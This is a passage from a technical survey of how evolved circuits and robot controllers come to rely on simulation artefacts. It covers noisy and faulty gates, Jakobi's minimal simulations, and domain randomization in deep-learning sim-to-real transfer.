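where r is a random number between −1 and 1, different for each gate, and m sets the strength of the noise. The signals inside the circuit could take any real value, and the program rounded only the final outputs to 0 or 1. With m = 0 and ordinary binary inputs, the gate is an ordinary digital multiplexer.

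The task was to multiply two two-bit numbers. The circuit has four inputs and four outputs, so its full truth table contains 64 output bits. Each candidate ran with 15 sets of random values, and evolution stopped once a circuit got all 64 bits right with every set. The noise raised the average number of generations needed to find a perfect circuit from about 2,000 at m = 0 to more than 30,000 at m = 0.25.

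When Miller and Hartmann retested the finished circuits with 50 new sets of random values, the average score dropped slightly. Some drop was likely, because a circuit that fails on 5% of the possible noise values still has a 46% chance of passing 15 independent draws, and a search over thousands of generations gives many such circuits a chance to pass. More draws would have lowered the risk of selecting one, but would have required more computation.

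Circuits evolved with strong noise also withstood noise above their training level better than circuits evolved with little noise, and they tended to have fewer gates. Miller and Hartmann think this is because every extra gate adds another noisy value, so a smaller circuit has less noise.

They then asked whether evolving a circuit to handle noise also helps it handle problems that were absent during evolution. They distinguish *robustness*, which concerns problems a designer expects, from *fault tolerance*, which concerns unexpected ones. To test fault tolerance, they used a gate whose output was stuck at 1. A correct multiplier's truth table has 50 zeros and 14 ones, so a fault that forces outputs to 1 does more damage on average than one that forces them to 0.

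They saw no clear benefit from the noise for small circuits. They then rewarded large circuits of up to 30 gates and accepted some that were imperfect even without faults. Among these, circuits evolved at m = 0.25 lost accuracy more gradually than those evolved without noise as the number of stuck gates rose. Circuits whose score included stuck gates tolerated them better still but took more computing to evolve. Noise therefore gave some protection against stuck gates even when evolution had not included them, but less than including them did, and perhaps only in circuits with spare gates.

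In the last experiment in *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, Miller and Hartmann drew the random values once at the start of each run and then kept them fixed. Each gate now had a constant offset, much like a manufacturing quirk, and evolution used the offsets as parts of the design. A score that also rewarded small circuits produced some multipliers with only six gates, although seven appears to be the minimum for purely digital gates of this kind. One of these circuits evolved at m = 0.4, where a gate's offset could be almost large enough to change how a 0 or a 1 rounds.

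When the values of r were redrawn for each test, a circuit had to work despite the variation, but when they were fixed, it could rely on them, as Thompson's tone discriminator relied on one chip's exact delays. A six-gate multiplier evolved with fixed values would probably fail with a different set of offsets.

Hartmann and other researchers in Trondheim later evolved adders and multipliers in simulations with both noise and failing gates, then tested them at other levels of each. On their project page, NTNU's *Evolvable Hardware*, they state the aim as circuits that tolerate a given level of both, and they also describe the circuits as exploiting the gates' imperfections. Such a circuit may work well at that level and still depend on imperfections that better hardware would lack.

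### Scoring circuits with faults in them

Thompson (1995), in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, had already proposed putting faults into the evaluation when a designer knows which faults matter, but warned that testing every candidate with every fault usually takes too long. If each candidate is instead tested with a random selection of faults, a fragile one can score well by luck. Thompson's example was a robot controller with 32 bits of memory, any of which might stick at the wrong value. If two of those 32 faults were crippling and each evaluation tried four at random, a fragile controller would face neither in about 76% of evaluations.

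Thompson also found that evolution can produce a little fault tolerance even when the tests include no faults. Mutation alters the offspring of good designs, so a design whose mutants also work leaves more successful descendants. In a toy example, the five-bit string 00000 scored 10 but all its near neighbours scored 0, while 11111 scored 9 and its one-bit mutants scored 5. Populations that started at 00000 had nearly always moved to the region around 11111 after 200 generations. This process helps a design tolerate a fault only if the fault has the same effect as a mutation. The benefit was small on more complicated artificial problems, where a single mutation reduced the fitness of evolved solutions 5% less than it reduced that of equally good solutions found by exhaustive search.

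Canham and Tyrrell (2002), in *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*, included faults when scoring an oscillator on a Xilinx FPGA and reported a twelvefold increase in fault tolerance over a control oscillator.

But a circuit can also overfit to the list of faults used to test it. *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2000) describes experiments at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on chips that are programmable down to single transistors. The team joined two cells, each with eight transistors and 24 switches, by six more switches, and created faults by forcing the joining switches open or closed. One target was an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs match. They tested each candidate on real chips with no fault, with switch 2 stuck closed, with switch 3 stuck open and with switch 5 stuck open,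 and averaged the four scores to get its fitness.

After 60 generations, the best circuit computed XNOR in all four states. Its configuration already had switch 2 closed and switches 3 and 5 open, so the listed faults did not change their positions. When Keymeulen and colleagues forced the same switches into the opposite positions, the circuit's performance degraded.

This is an excellent solution if the switches can fail only in the listed directions. If they can fail either way, the circuit relied on an artefact shared by all the tests, the fixed direction of each fault. Including both directions would have closed this loophole, because no setting of a switch matches both. The circuit's tolerance was not entirely specific to the listed faults, since it also computed XNOR, though less well, under three faults that had played no part in its evolution, all on the other joining switches.

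*Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits* (2010) describes simulating faults with a resistor that could appear anywhere in the circuit with any value, rather than using a short list of faults. The method scores each circuit by its worst performance. This leaves far fewer regularities to exploit, but it takes a lot of computation because every candidate needs many simulations.

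### Relying on a varied population instead

Keymeulen and colleagues compared training on listed faults with training that didn't target any particular fault. For the second approach, they evolved a population under normal conditions and kept every member. When a fault occurred, they tested the whole population on the damaged circuit and switched to the best member. If none worked well enough, they resumed evolution with the fault in place.

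The best XNOR circuit from this method failed under four of six faults. For two of those four, the final population already contained a variant that worked. The other two required more evolution, which took 30 generations for one of them, half as many as starting from a random population.

Keymeulen and colleagues ran the same comparison on a simulated analogue multiplier. Averaged over the tests, the population method scored 9.5% higher than training on listed faults for the XNOR gate and 1.4% higher for the multiplier. It also evaluated 57.1% fewer circuits for the gate and 20% fewer for the multiplier. They concluded that the population method was better.

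The comparison favours the population method in some ways. Keymeulen and colleagues searched the final populations of both methods for variants that coped better with a fault, but resumed evolution after a fault only for the population method. Three of the multiplier tests also forced switches into positions that the population's best circuit already used, so those faults had no effect on it. Training on faults yields a single circuit that keeps working when one of those faults occurs, whereas the population method can deal with unforeseen faults, but the system fails until it has found a replacement.

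The replacement circuit may also depend on the damage. In 1995, Thompson introduced a permanent memory fault into the robot controller. The population's fitness fell sharply, then recovered within ten generations. Thompson pointed out that a lasting fault is just another component available to evolution. The new controllers in that experiment merely tolerated the fault, but a circuit that used a fault could fail if the fault later cleared. Recovery also requires a way to measure fitness after the damage. Keymeulen and colleagues left open how to protect the evolutionary machinery from faults.

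## Minimal simulations and the envelope of noise, 1997 to 1998

By the mid-1990s most researchers in evolutionary robotics agreed that a controller would probably transfer to a real robot if it evolved in a simulation based on careful measurements, with the right amount of noise. But nobody could say in general what the right amount was, or what a simulation could safely leave out. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff warned in 1996 that careful simulations would become harder to build as robots became more complex, until they took more time to design than they saved or ran no faster than the real robots. Evolving controllers on real robots was slow too, and Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada had needed 65 hours to evolve simple obstacle avoidance on a Khepera robot.

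In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed using deliberately crude simulations, with random variation to stop controllers from relying on the crude parts. According to the *radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis*, controllers that do reliably well in such a simulation will also work on the real robot, and "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulation is.

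### The argument for transfer

Jakobi counts a transfer as successful if the real robot reliably does the task, even if it moves differently from the simulated one, which leaves some room for error. Controllers that keep correcting themselves with feedback usually tolerate larger errors than those that run a fixed sequence of movements.

Every simulation leaves out some of the world and gets the rest slightly wrong. To deal with the omissions, the designer chooses a *base set*, a list of interactions between robot and environment that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The parts of the simulation that model these interactions are its *base set aspects*. But a simulated sensor has to return some number even when it points at something the designer never modelled, so the program fills the gaps with arbitrary values. These *implementation aspects* have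 no basis in reality, but a controller can still come to depend on them.

A controller is *base set exclusive* if it relies only on base set aspects, and *base set robust* if it tolerates errors in how the simulation models them. Jakobi argues that a controller with both properties will transfer to the real robot. Let S(b, i) be a controller's score when the base set aspects have values b and the implementation aspects have values i. If the controller is exclusive, S does not depend on i, so differences between the simulated and real i do not affect the score. If it is robust, S stays high for every b within some distance of the modeled values. A controller with both properties will therefore do well on the real robot as long as the real b lies within that distance.

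This conclusion follows almost from the definitions. The uncertain part is whether random variation makes evolution produce controllers with both properties. Jakobi gives a recipe for building a simulation that should do so:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulation that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that a controller can score well reliably only by ignoring it.
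3. Vary every base set aspect from trial to trial too, enough to cover the likely modelling errors but not so much that no good controller evolves.

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) condenses the last two steps into completely randomizing the parts of a simulation that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing the parts that do. A simulation is *minimal* if the designer keeps the base set as small as the task allows and models it for speed rather than accuracy.

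The second step makes a shared artefact differ between conditions, so any controller that relies on it scores lower on average.

### Why the variation has to come between trials

A controller can come to depend on noise that is added at every time step, because that noise is present in every trial, as it was for the double-noise light seeker that Jakobi and colleagues evolved in 1995. To prevent this, the program has to vary the noise level from one trial to the next, so that the controller also faces trials with little noise. Each trial should still include realistic sensor noise, but Jakobi treats that noise as part of the base set, so its level should vary too.

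Jakobi illustrates the rule with a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A programmer who knows only this interval must still decide how the simulation chooses values within it. If the simulated sensor returns 7 every time, a controller might rely on the reading being steady, and if it returns a new random number at each step, a controller might rely on the reading constantly changing. Only the interval has a basis in reality, so the program should choose values in different ways in different trials.

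### A T-maze made of two corridors

The first test was a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp shining from the left or the right, and reached a T-junction, where it had to turn towards the side the lamp had been on.

Jakobi simulated the T-maze as two separate straight corridors, because the Khepera's infrared sensors have a range of only about 8 cm, and at that range nearly every part of a T-maze gives the same readings as an endless straight corridor. When the robot had travelled a set distance down the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of the second and turned it by 90 degrees. The robot then had a wall in front and open corridor on both sides, as at a real junction. However, the wall behind it was unbroken, whereas a real maze has an opening where the robot entered the junction.

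Jakobi treated the false stretch of wall, and about 5 cm on either side of it, as an implementation aspect. When this area was within range, the sensors returned their maximum values in some trials, low values in others and random values in others. A controller that used these readings to decide when or where to turn would have gone wrong in many trials.

The base set had three members: how the robot moves in response to motor signals, how its infrared sensors respond to long straight walls, and how its light sensors respond to a bright lamp. The whole simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables. It ignored momentum, and Jakobi chose one constant in the sensor model "fairly arbitrarily". An infrared sensor gave its maximum reading V_max when the wall was closer than a distance b, and zero when it was further away than a distance a. In between, the reading fell in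 a straight line with the distance d:

V = V_max (a − d)/(a − b)

At the start of each trial, the program drew new values for the following:

| Feature | Range | Type of aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the lamp | left or right | implementation |
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm | implementation |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | implementation |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm | implementation |
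| Starting angle | up to 22.5° either way | implementation |
| Readings from the wall behind the robot | maximum, low or random | implementation |
| Constant error in wheel speed | up to about 1 cm per second | base set |
| Sensor constant a | 7.1 to 10.1 | base set |
| Sensor constant b | 4.1 to 6.1 | base set |

The error in wheel speed made the robot curve when it should have gone straight, so a controller had to keep correcting its course. Varying a and b changed how far away the robot could sense a wall.

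A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials of 15 simulated seconds each. Each trial's score was the distance travelled plus a bonus of 100 for turning the right way. A controller that ignored the lamp and always turned left would earn the bonus in half its trials on average, but it had a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning it in all ten. A run scored tens of thousands of controllers, so some probably did. Jakobi limited the effect of this luck by rescoring both parents every time they produced an offspring.

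A run simulated 45 million seconds in about four hours on a workstation, roughly 3,000 times faster than real time. Jakobi loaded one of the evolved networks onto a real Khepera and tested it 60 times, with 20 trials in each of three mazes whose corridors were 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The lamp was on the left in half the trials and on the right in the rest. The robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials.

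A controller with a true success rate of 95% would succeed 60 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so this one was probably more reliable than that. The 11 cm corridor was also narrower than any in the simulation, so the controller tolerated at least a little variation beyond its training range. But a narrow corridor leaves the robot little room to stray, so a corridor wider than 23 cm, which was not tried, might have been harder.

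### A triangle and a square under flickering lights

The second test used the Sussex gantry robot, a camera unit that hangs from a frame above a small black-walled arena and moves as if it had wheels. A white paper triangle and a white paper square hung on one wall, and the robot had to go to the triangle. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, had evolved controllers for this task on the gantry itself, which took about 36 hours. Jakobi reports that these controllers were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting but failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds. The Sussex group then hung lamps above the arena that switched on and off at different frequencies. The old controllers failed completely under these "disco lights".

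For the new controllers, evolution chose which individual pixels of the camera image to use as inputs. The lamps could change a pixel's grey level drastically, but Jakobi noted that a pixel showing the black wall almost always had a value between 0 and 13, and a pixel showing either white shape almost always had a value of 14 or 15. The base set contained only these two facts and a model of the robot's movement.

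How a pixel's value changed within its interval was an implementation aspect. In each trial, the program used one of three methods:

- Each pixel had its own random value, which changed at random times, every two seconds on average.
- Each pixel had its own random value, which changed only when the robot turned.
- All pixels in the same interval had the same value, which stayed fixed for the whole trial.

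Pixels that showed the floor or ceiling could take any value from 0 to 15, so controllers could not learn anything from them. None of the three methods modeled the real lamps, but a controller that could cope with all three was expected to need only the difference between the two intervals. That difference persisted under the disco lights.

Jakobi varied the base set to account for the gantry's defects. Its mirror was slightly warped and misaligned, so in each trial he tilted the simulated view by 1 to 8 degrees, shifted it sideways by up to 3 degrees, and moved the corners of the triangle and square by up to 5 cm. The real motors slipped and stuck, so the program also varied the robot's momentum and added errors to its wheel speeds.

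One evolved network then ran 200 trials on the real gantry under the disco lights. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when the triangle was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left. In the three failures with the triangle on the left, the robot missed it on the first turn and ran out of time. One of the other two failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the lights. A shadow may have made white paper too dark for its interval, in which case the base set was briefly inaccurate. Jakobi could not explain the fifth failure.

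The comparison with the earlier 80% is not controlled, because Jakobi also changed the network type, the visual inputs and the evolutionary algorithm. The improvement is still impressive, because the lighting was much harder this time. One limitation is that the real trials used the same four starting positions as the simulation.

In *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) went on to evolve more than 50 successful controllers for the task, using four styles of network and random starting positions. They counted a controller as successful only if it reached the triangle in at least 30 successive trials on the real gantry. The count therefore leaves out any controllers that failed to transfer, and we can't tell from it how many there were, although the researchers do say that controllers from the minimal simulation worked perfectly on the robot.

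All of these controllers used one or both of two closely related strategies. In one, the controller compared two pixels, one above the other. As the robot swung towards the triangle, the lower pixel turned white well before the upper one, because the triangle is wider at the bottom. The upright edge of a rectangle produced no such delay. This is a good solution for an arena with these two shapes, but the controller detects a sloping edge rather than a triangle, and would probably accept other shapes with a similar slope. The simulation varied the lighting and geometry a great deal, but every trial used the same two shapes.

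### An eight-legged robot without added noise

Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes the third experiment, which used a robot about 30 cm long with eight legs and sixteen motors. The robot had to walk forwards, turn away from obstacles within range of its infrared sensors, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers or whiskers. A full simulation would have had to cover legs colliding, the belly dragging, and legs pushing against each other. None of these happens when the robot is walking well, so Jakobi modelled only that case.

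The simulation calculated a separate speed for each side of the robot. It multiplied each leg's forward or backward push by a factor between 0 and 1, which was higher when the leg was lower, and added up the results for each side. For example, two legs on one side might push the robot forwards by 0.1 each while the other two return for the next step, pushing it backwards by 0.1 each. If all four are at the same height, the pushes cancel and the speed is 0. If the pushing legs have a factor of 0.8 and the returning legs a factor of 0.2, the speed is 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12. With factors of 1 and 0, it is 0.2.

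This is wrong for most gaits, since a leg in the air does not push a real robot. But the highest speed came from keeping the pushing legs on the ground and the returning legs well clear of it, and the model is approximately right for such a gait. The gradual increase in speed also allowed evolution to proceed by small improvements. Penalties for losing balance and for touching the ground with the belly discouraged other gaits.

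The safeguard here was the way behaviour was scored rather than randomness. An inaccurate part of a simulation is harmless if no behaviour that exploits it scores as well as the intended behaviour. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers evolved because that condition was not met. Jakobi could meet it because it was clear in advance what good walking involves, and the physics of good walking was simple. He acknowledges that this will not be true of many robots and tasks.

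Practically every run evolved controllers that did reliably well, within about 3,500 generations or 14 hours of computing. Jakobi states that they made the real robot walk, turn and back away satisfactorily, but does not give the number of trials. The robot had no sensors to record leg positions, so the published traces show only the motor signals. The simulation varied only the order of the four situations at random (no obstacle, an obstacle on the left, one on the right, and a touch on the bumper). Jakobi found that it was close enough to reality without further variation. The experiment therefore supports the approach of modelling only successful behaviour, but it does not test the envelope of noise.

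Because of a programming error, the program for a while in effect applied the penalty for losing balance at random, yet controllers evolved that walked well on the real robot. A penalty that falls equally often on every gait makes the scores noisier but does not favour any gait. An error that consistently rewarded losing balance would have been more dangerous.

### Where the method can fail

The base set appears to list everything a controller may use, which would be a very strong protection. Jakobi recounts the well-known story of a military neural network that was meant to spot tanks in photographs but learned to tell morning from afternoon, because all the tank pictures were taken in the morning. He claims that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation, since the time of day would not be in the base set.

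But a controller can still use something left out of the base set unless the designer notices it and randomizes it. Jakobi calls this the most difficult part of the second step, because implementation aspects often arise by accident and can be subtle. In the tank story, the designers would have had to notice that the light differed between the two sets of pictures, and they could then have fixed the problem without a theory of simulation.

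The random versions of an aspect may also all have something in common. Jakobi admits that this is very hard to rule out in practice, but argues that if the variation is wide enough, it is much easier to evolve a controller that ignores the aspect than one that uses what its versions share. The T-maze simulation contained a possible example. In every trial, the robot jumped instantly from the first corridor to the middle of the second, while a real Khepera enters the junction gradually. A controller could have used the sudden change in its readings as the signal to turn. The 60 real trials indicate that the tested network did not depend on the jump, but the simulation could not have revealed such a dependence.

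Too much variation can prevent good controllers from evolving. This qualifies the claim that inaccuracy does not matter, because a less accurate model needs wider variation to cover its errors, which makes the task harder. For the gantry task, Jakobi first used the type of network from the 1994 experiments. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller, and Jakobi concluded that these networks probably could not handle so much uncertainty.

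That conclusion was too pessimistic. In the 1998 experiments, Jakobi and colleagues evolved successful controllers with the old type of network, although these used single pixels as inputs and took 6,000 or more generations to evolve. A new type, in which simulated gases spread through the network and changed how its neurons responded, often needed fewer than 500. So a failed run does not prove that the variation is too wide for any controller to handle, because a longer search or a different network may succeed with the same simulation.

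A minimal simulation also prevents evolution from using helpful physics outside the base set. Thompson's tone discriminator relied on effects that no designer would have listed, and Jakobi cites Thompson's work as a beautiful example of what evolution can do when it is free to use anything in the real world. Excluding such effects keeps the resulting behaviour from depending on the details of one particular laboratory.

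Whether the method remains practical for harder tasks depends on the size of the base set they need. Jakobi pointed out that a long maze with many lamps and junctions would need hardly any more simulation than a single T-junction, because the robot would sense the same kinds of walls and lamps throughout. A task that depends on many complicated physical interactions would not have this advantage, and Jakobi thought it too early to say how common such tasks would be.

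### Tests by other researchers

Neither the T-maze nor the gantry experiment included a comparison run without the random variation, so they show that controllers can transfer from very crude simulations, but not that the randomness was responsible. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because if a controller fails on the real robot, a defender can always say that the designer missed an implementation aspect or varied something too little. Jakobi presents it as a methodology to judge by its usefulness rather than a single claim that an experiment could disprove.

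In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera whose battery ran down unless the robot crossed a charging area in one corner of the arena, next to a lamp. The score rewarded moving fast and staying away from walls, and a robot that recharged could keep scoring for longer. Seth compared two versions of this minimal simulation. One had a lot of noise both within and between trials, and the other had very little noise within trials and no variation between them.

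Both versions produced controllers with equally high scores in simulation. The high-noise controllers also worked consistently on a real Khepera, apart from an occasional bump into a wall, but the low-noise ones did not transfer effectively. Seth then examined six controllers of each kind. The low-noise ones drove in straight lines and turned when they met a wall, and in an arena that never changed, this route happened to cross the charging area regularly. The high-noise ones used the lamp to find the charger. They searched around the place where the charging area should have been when Seth removed it in simulation, and began to circle when Seth removed the lamp. The low-noise controllers carried on as before.

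The low-noise controllers had relied on the arena's fixed layout, and the noisy version made the layout unreliable by changing the sizes of the arena and the charging area between trials. This strongly supports varying the conditions, but it does not show that the variation must come between trials, because Seth changed the noise within trials and between trials at once. Seth also relied on noise within trials to make controllers robust to modelling errors, whereas Jakobi wanted variation between trials for that purpose as well.

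Noise also made evolution faster in Seth's experiment, whereas it had made evolution harder in the gantry experiments. Seth speculates informally that noise stopped the simple wall-bouncing strategy from being somewhere the search could get stuck. If so, variation speeds up evolution when it rules out a poor strategy that the search would otherwise tend to settle on, but slows it down when it mainly makes a good strategy harder to carry out.

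Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, looked for a substitute that would not require the designer to analyse each simulation. The method adds random noise to a network's connection weights each time the program builds the network from its genotype. Stanton evolved simulated four-legged robots to climb over a wall, with and without this noise, and then tested them with randomly varying friction, which was new to both groups. The robots evolved without noise did significantly worse than they had with fixed friction, but those evolved with noise did not. With varying friction, a randomly chosen result from the noise-trained group beat one from the other group about 76% of the time. The figure was already about 75% with fixed friction, so most of the advantage came from generally better controllers rather than from tolerance of the new friction.

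Stanton did not test the controllers on a real robot, and says the experiment does not establish weight noise as a substitute for the second step of Jakobi's recipe. There is good reason to doubt that it could be one, because a false wall behind the robot would still be there in every trial. Weight noise penalises networks that need exact weights, but a network could evolve to use the wall in a way that tolerates small weight changes.

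Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis want simulators to estimate how much each predicted score can be trusted. In a minimal simulation, the designer makes that judgement before evolution starts, without knowing which behaviours will evolve.

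## Domain randomization in deep learning, 2016 to 2019

Jakobi wrote a new simulation for each task and left out everything the task did not need. From 2016, deep learning researchers instead used general-purpose physics and graphics software and randomized its settings. They also trained much larger neural networks, which could interpret camera images or control a hand with 24 joints. OpenAI ran or took part in most of the founding experiments.

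### Averaging over simulators

Let ξ be a list of values for everything the program can vary in a simulator, such as masses, friction, delays and the colours of the walls. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return, in that simulator, of a policy whose network has the weights θ. Ordinary training raises J(θ, ξ) for a single ξ. Domain randomization, in the notation of Muratore and colleagues, maximizes the average

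J(θ) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [J(θ, ξ)]

where p(ξ) is a probability distribution over simulators. Nobody computes this average exactly. The program draws a ξ from p, runs an episode with the current policy, and repeats this many times, adjusting the weights as it goes so that the return rises.

The designer chooses p, and which policy has the best average can depend on that choice. In the invented example with three strategies, the strategy that relied on an accident had the higher average when the accident was common enough. A policy can also fail badly under rare conditions and still have the best average.

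For images, the program varies textures, lights and camera positions, and it can draw a new scene for every picture. For dynamics, it varies quantities such as mass, friction, motor strength, delay and sensor noise. It usually draws the physical parameters at the start of an episode and holds them fixed until the end. Muratore and colleagues call this the most common approach, although it has no rigorous theoretical justification. They use a stack of cubes to illustrate the practical problem with redrawing the parameters at every step. If the cubes changed size but kept their positions, they would overlap or lose contact, and moving them to prevent this would create motion unrelated to the robot.

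Redrawing friction independently at each step would also make its average nearly the same in every episode, and a policy could come to rely on that average. Over 100 steps, the average would vary only a tenth as much as a single draw. Sensor noise changes at every step, but its overall level should still vary between episodes, as Jakobi had recommended.

### Random hallways and random textures

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a network to fly a small drone through buildings using only simulated images. The network divided each camera image into 41 by 41 cells and estimated how safe it would be to fly towards each one. They trained it in nine hallway layouts, covering the walls with randomly chosen textures such as wood, metal, carpet and stone, placing the lights at random, and varying the furniture and the camera's height and angle.

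In one building at the University of California, Berkeley, the real drone had 6 collisions over 164 metres when flown by the network trained with reinforcement learning. With a simpler network that only predicted whether there was an obstacle within one metre, it had 13 collisions over 162 metres. In a second building with narrower hallways and glossy walls, the drone had 4 collisions with the first network and 7 with the second, over about 54 metres each. Both networks had learned from the same kind of simulated hallways, so the difference between them measures the benefit of reinforcement learning rather than of randomization.

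Sadeghi and Levine tested the randomization on a simpler task, in which a network marked the free space in 620 real images from the two buildings. A network trained on the randomized hallways did better than one trained on the same nine layouts with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than one trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings. The first comparison isolates the effect of randomization better, because the reconstruction had less varied layouts as well as less varied surfaces.

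One flight ended in a crash into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind the drone. The simulated hallways contained no reflective doors, so during training a view of an open hallway always meant open space. All the simulated hallways shared this artefact, so varying the wall textures could not have exposed it.

The Berkeley drone needed only a rough estimate of where the walls were. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues asked whether the method could also be precise enough for picking up objects. They hypothesized that if the simulated scenes varied enough, the network would treat a real scene as one more variation.

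Their network took a single webcam image and estimated the position of one object on a table. In every training image, the object, the table, the floor and the robot had random textures, each a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern. The program also varied the lights, moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and added up to ten distractor objects. The height of the table stayed fixed, because a small near object is hard to distinguish from a large distant one with a single uncalibrated camera.

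On 480 real images of eight geometric shapes, the detectors had an average error of about 1.5 cm. Their error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so they still depended somewhat on the simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some on very cluttered tables.

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the randomization. Without distractors in training, the average error on real images of a lone object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but with other objects on the table it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, because those detectors had not been trained to tell the target from anything else. Keeping the camera fixed in training had a smaller effect, raising the error for a lone object to 2.0 cm, and removing random image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy also fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 combinations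 of textures and lighting.

A later OpenAI experiment shows how misleading results from an unvaried simulation can be. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks to estimate a cube's orientation from three cameras. The network trained without randomization had an error of 4.0° on simulated images and 128.8° on real ones, which is no better than guessing at random (an average error of about 126°). With randomization, the error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

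*Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020) found that more realistic graphics improved accuracy, although early successes had suggested that realism was unnecessary. The study trained detectors on eight levels of image quality, with 30,000 images for each object at each level. The error in position across the image fell from 4.37 cm at the lowest level to 0.53 cm at the highest. Most of the improvement came from adding directional lights, which reduced the error to 1.44 cm, and better shadows also helped considerably.

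For these detectors, the approximate colours of the object and background were known in advance, and the scenes had no distractors. In a second experiment, with unfamiliar and cluttered scenes, Alghonaim and Johns found that random textures and distractors both mattered. The two results fit Jakobi's division of a simulation into aspects that a controller may use and aspects that it must ignore. The simulator has to get shading roughly right because shading gives information about an object's shape and position, but it can replace the pattern on the table, which gives no such information, with anything.

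### Pushing a puck with the wrong physics

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied domain randomization to the simulator's physics. A robot arm with seven joints had to push a puck to a random target on a table. The reward at each step was 0 when the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise.

At the start of each episode, the program drew random values for 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. The simulated puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kg, while the real one weighed about 0.2 kg. Peng and colleagues made little effort to match the simulation to the robot, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

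The main policy used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which has a memory because it carries internal values from one time step to the next. For comparison, Peng and colleagues also trained networks without memory, and LSTM policies with some of the parameters held fixed. The counts below are calculated from the success rates they report for the real arm.

| Policy | What varied in training | Successes on the real arm |
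|---|---|---|
| LSTM | everything | 25 of 28 |
| No memory, but given the last eight states and actions | everything | 14 of 20 |
| No memory | everything | 8 of 12 |
| No memory | nothing | 0 of 10 |
| LSTM | everything except the masses of the arm's parts | 14 of 22 |
| LSTM | everything except the puck's friction | 13 of 27 |
| LSTM | everything except the time between actions | 5 of 17 |
| LSTM | everything except sensor noise | 3 of 12 |

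Two of the networks had no memory and differed only in what varied during training, so comparing them provides the control run that Jakobi's T-maze and gantry experiments lacked. The network trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and the other in none of 10, so randomization almost certainly made the difference. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the gap between 25 of 28 with memory and 8 of 12 without it could be partly luck.

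Randomizing the timing had a surprisingly large effect. The usual interval between actions was 40 milliseconds, and the random addition averaged only 1 to 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. Without it, the success rate fell from 89% to 29%. The constant interval was a shared artefact that looked harmless, and a designer relying on intuition might well have varied the masses but not the timing.

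Peng and colleagues also attached a bag of potato crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced the friction. The LSTM policy still succeeded in 91% of its trials.

### A hand that turns a block

In 2018 OpenAI applied the same approach to the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose motors pull on tendons to move the joints. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, took too long or completed 50 rotations. The policy's reward was the reduction in the angle to the target, plus 5 for each target reached and minus 20 for a drop. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulator as a rough approximation. The simulator turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and treated the soft fingertips as rigid.

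The team used three kinds of protection. The first was to withhold some sensors from the policy. The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but their readings also depend on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, which the team could not model well. Withholding these readings prevented the policy from exploiting errors in the simulation of the sensors.

The second protection was to vary the physical parameters, mostly around measured values and over narrower ranges than in the pushing task. For example, friction varied by 30% either way and the size of the block by 5%. The third was to add crude versions of effects that the simulator lacked. In each episode, every motor had a 50% chance of acting 80 milliseconds late. The program also added slack to the joints, occasionally froze a fingertip's reported position as if the tracking system had lost it, and pushed the block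 with small random forces.

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies with different parts of this variation and alternated their trials on the real hand, so that wear would affect them equally. The policy trained with all of it completed a median of 13 rotations in a row. The median was 2 without varied physics, 2 without the added effects and 0 without any randomization. Each figure comes from only ten trials of one policy, and trials of the fully randomized policy ranged from 1 to 50 rotations. But the policy trained without randomization never completed more than 6.

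Removing only the sensor noise lowered the median to 8.5, which is not a clear difference. The motion-capture system that tracked the block had very little noise. When the policy relied on cameras instead, removing the sensor noise from training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

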